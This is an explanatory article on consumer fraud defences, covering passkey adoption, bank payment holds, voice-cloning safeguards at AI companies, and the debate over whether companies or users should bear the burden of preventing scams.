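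Many people already have a passkey. More than 5 billion were in use worldwide by September 2026, according to Liang's *Singapore expands Singpass passkeys to Android users* (2026), though one person can have dozens. Half of Google's British users have set one up, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says it’s time to switch to passkeys*. In Japan, more than 120 companies and services offer passkeys, over twice as many as a year earlier, and stockbrokers are interested in them as a defence against phishing, according to ケータイ Watch's *「パスキー」導入企業・サービスが120を突破、フィッシング詐欺抑止に証券会社から注目* (2026).

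Actual use is lower. Logins with passkeys have doubled in data from Dashlane, which sells a password manager (Muncaster (2026), *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*), but passkeys remain a secondary option (McConvey (2026), *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability*). Even among security professionals, 87% of whom knew about passkeys, 43% still logged in to work with passwords, according to a survey by Yubico and Okta, two companies that sell login products (Pogorelec (2026), *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*).

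An account is only as safe as its weakest way in. If a bank offers passkeys but still accepts a password and a text code, a scammer can use a fake page to claim that the passkey isn't working and ask for those instead. Passkeys would therefore provide most of their protection once services let customers turn off the older methods and make account recovery equally hard to abuse.

The data on passkey adoption are also much better than the data on fraud prevented. The case for passkeys rests mainly on how they work, which is a strong reason to expect them to defeat fake login pages, but not other frauds. White (2026), in *Authentication does not equal authorization*, points out that a passkey confirms who logged in, not what they intended. It doesn't stop someone from logging in properly and moving their savings at a fraudster's request. The malware that steals browser cookies can also get around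 a passkey.

### Bank holds and fraud blocks

A bank can still stop a payment after every rule has failed. The traveller who called a false airline number had approved a $4,500 charge, which American Express blocked. But the FTC advised in 2024 that a bank or investment fund probably won't stop a transfer to a scammer. Fraudsters tell victims to lie if the bank asks questions, and may stay on the phone to make sure they do.

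Fraud is also very rare among bank transfers. Suppose that customers make 1 million transfers, of which 100 are fraudulent. A system that holds 80% of the frauds and 0.5% of the honest transfers stops 80 frauds and about 5,000 honest transfers, so fewer than 2% of its holds are right. If the bank instead checks only the 20,000 large transfers to new payees, and 80 of the frauds are among them, it stops 64 frauds and about 100 honest transfers at the same rates. This raises the share of holds that are right to 39%, but the bank misses 16 more frauds.

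A coached customer can click past a warning or answer a question falsely, but can't get around an automatic delay that holds a transfer until the next day. In the meantime, the customer may phone a relative, as Del Mastro eventually did. The bank doesn't have to decide whether the payment is fraudulent, so an honest customer's purchase is delayed by a day but still goes through. However, a patient fraudster can keep a victim frightened for longer than that, and a delay on transfers doesn't cover cash that a customer has already withdrawn.

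People can choose some of this protection for themselves. Military Consumer says that bank accounts have fewer protections than credit cards, and that people who move money out of their account for a scammer will probably not get it back. Paying unfamiliar shops by credit card is therefore a useful rule that doesn't depend on the buyer spotting a fake shop.

### Safeguards run by AI companies

AI companies could make several of these rules less necessary. For example, an assistant could take phone numbers only from verified listings and ask the user before paying a new shop. But such safeguards protect people only if most companies adopt them. In March 2025, Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products. With four of them (Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify and ElevenLabs), its researchers had little trouble copying someone's voice from a public recording. Users only had to tick a box confirming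 that they had the right to do so. Descript and Resemble AI had made this harder, but a fraudster can use one of the other four. The companies may have changed their products since.

If one assistant stops giving out false phone numbers, its own users are safer whatever its rivals do. A company therefore has more reason to filter out fraud aimed at its customers than to refuse requests that would help them defraud strangers.

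### Who should carry the burden?

One argument for better public advice is that some checks can be made only by the person concerned. A bank doesn't know whether Del Mastro's daughter is at work, for example. Advice also reaches people immediately, while replacing every password could take a decade. Grimes of KnowBe4 makes a similar case for training employees, though his company sells the training.

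Others hold that advice shifts the cost of fraud to users. Companies choose to send codes that fraudsters can steal, to accept instant transfers to new payees, or to show unverified phone numbers, and when fraud follows, customers hear that they should have been more careful. The Hacklore signatories and Ho and colleagues lean towards this view. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports criticises some voice-cloning companies for not taking basic steps.

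This view has some force because people's time is valuable. Gallup's survey estimates that 15 million Americans lost roughly $68 billion to scams in 2025, or about $250 for each of the country's some 270 million adults. A set of rules that prevented a tenth of the losses would be worth $25 a year to the average adult. If an hour of their time is worth $25, the rules are worth following only if they take less than an hour a year. Inspecting emails for two minutes a day takes 12 hours a year, while calling back a few times a year could take less than one.

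The estimate of losses is uncertain. The FTC's count of reported losses to impostors is about a twentieth as large, but it covers only one kind of fraud, and many victims never report. If the true total is lower than the estimate, people can justify spending even less time on advice.

Making companies pay has drawbacks too. Banks that refund every victim will delay more legitimate payments and pass some of the expense on to customers, and a few customers may take less care. Under a compromise Britain adopted in October 2024, payment firms must refund most people whom fraudsters trick into a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost. This gives the bank that holds the fraudster's account a reason to close it. The rule doesn't cover people who paid in gold or gift cards.

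The two sides disagree less about individual cases than about who should act first. A bank can replace text codes far more easily than its customers can learn to recognise every fake login page, so it makes little sense to blame customers for typing in a code. Advice is hardest to defend in cases like this, where a company could have removed the choice. It is easiest to defend where people have information that no company has. For example, only a family can agree on a code word or know which number to call.
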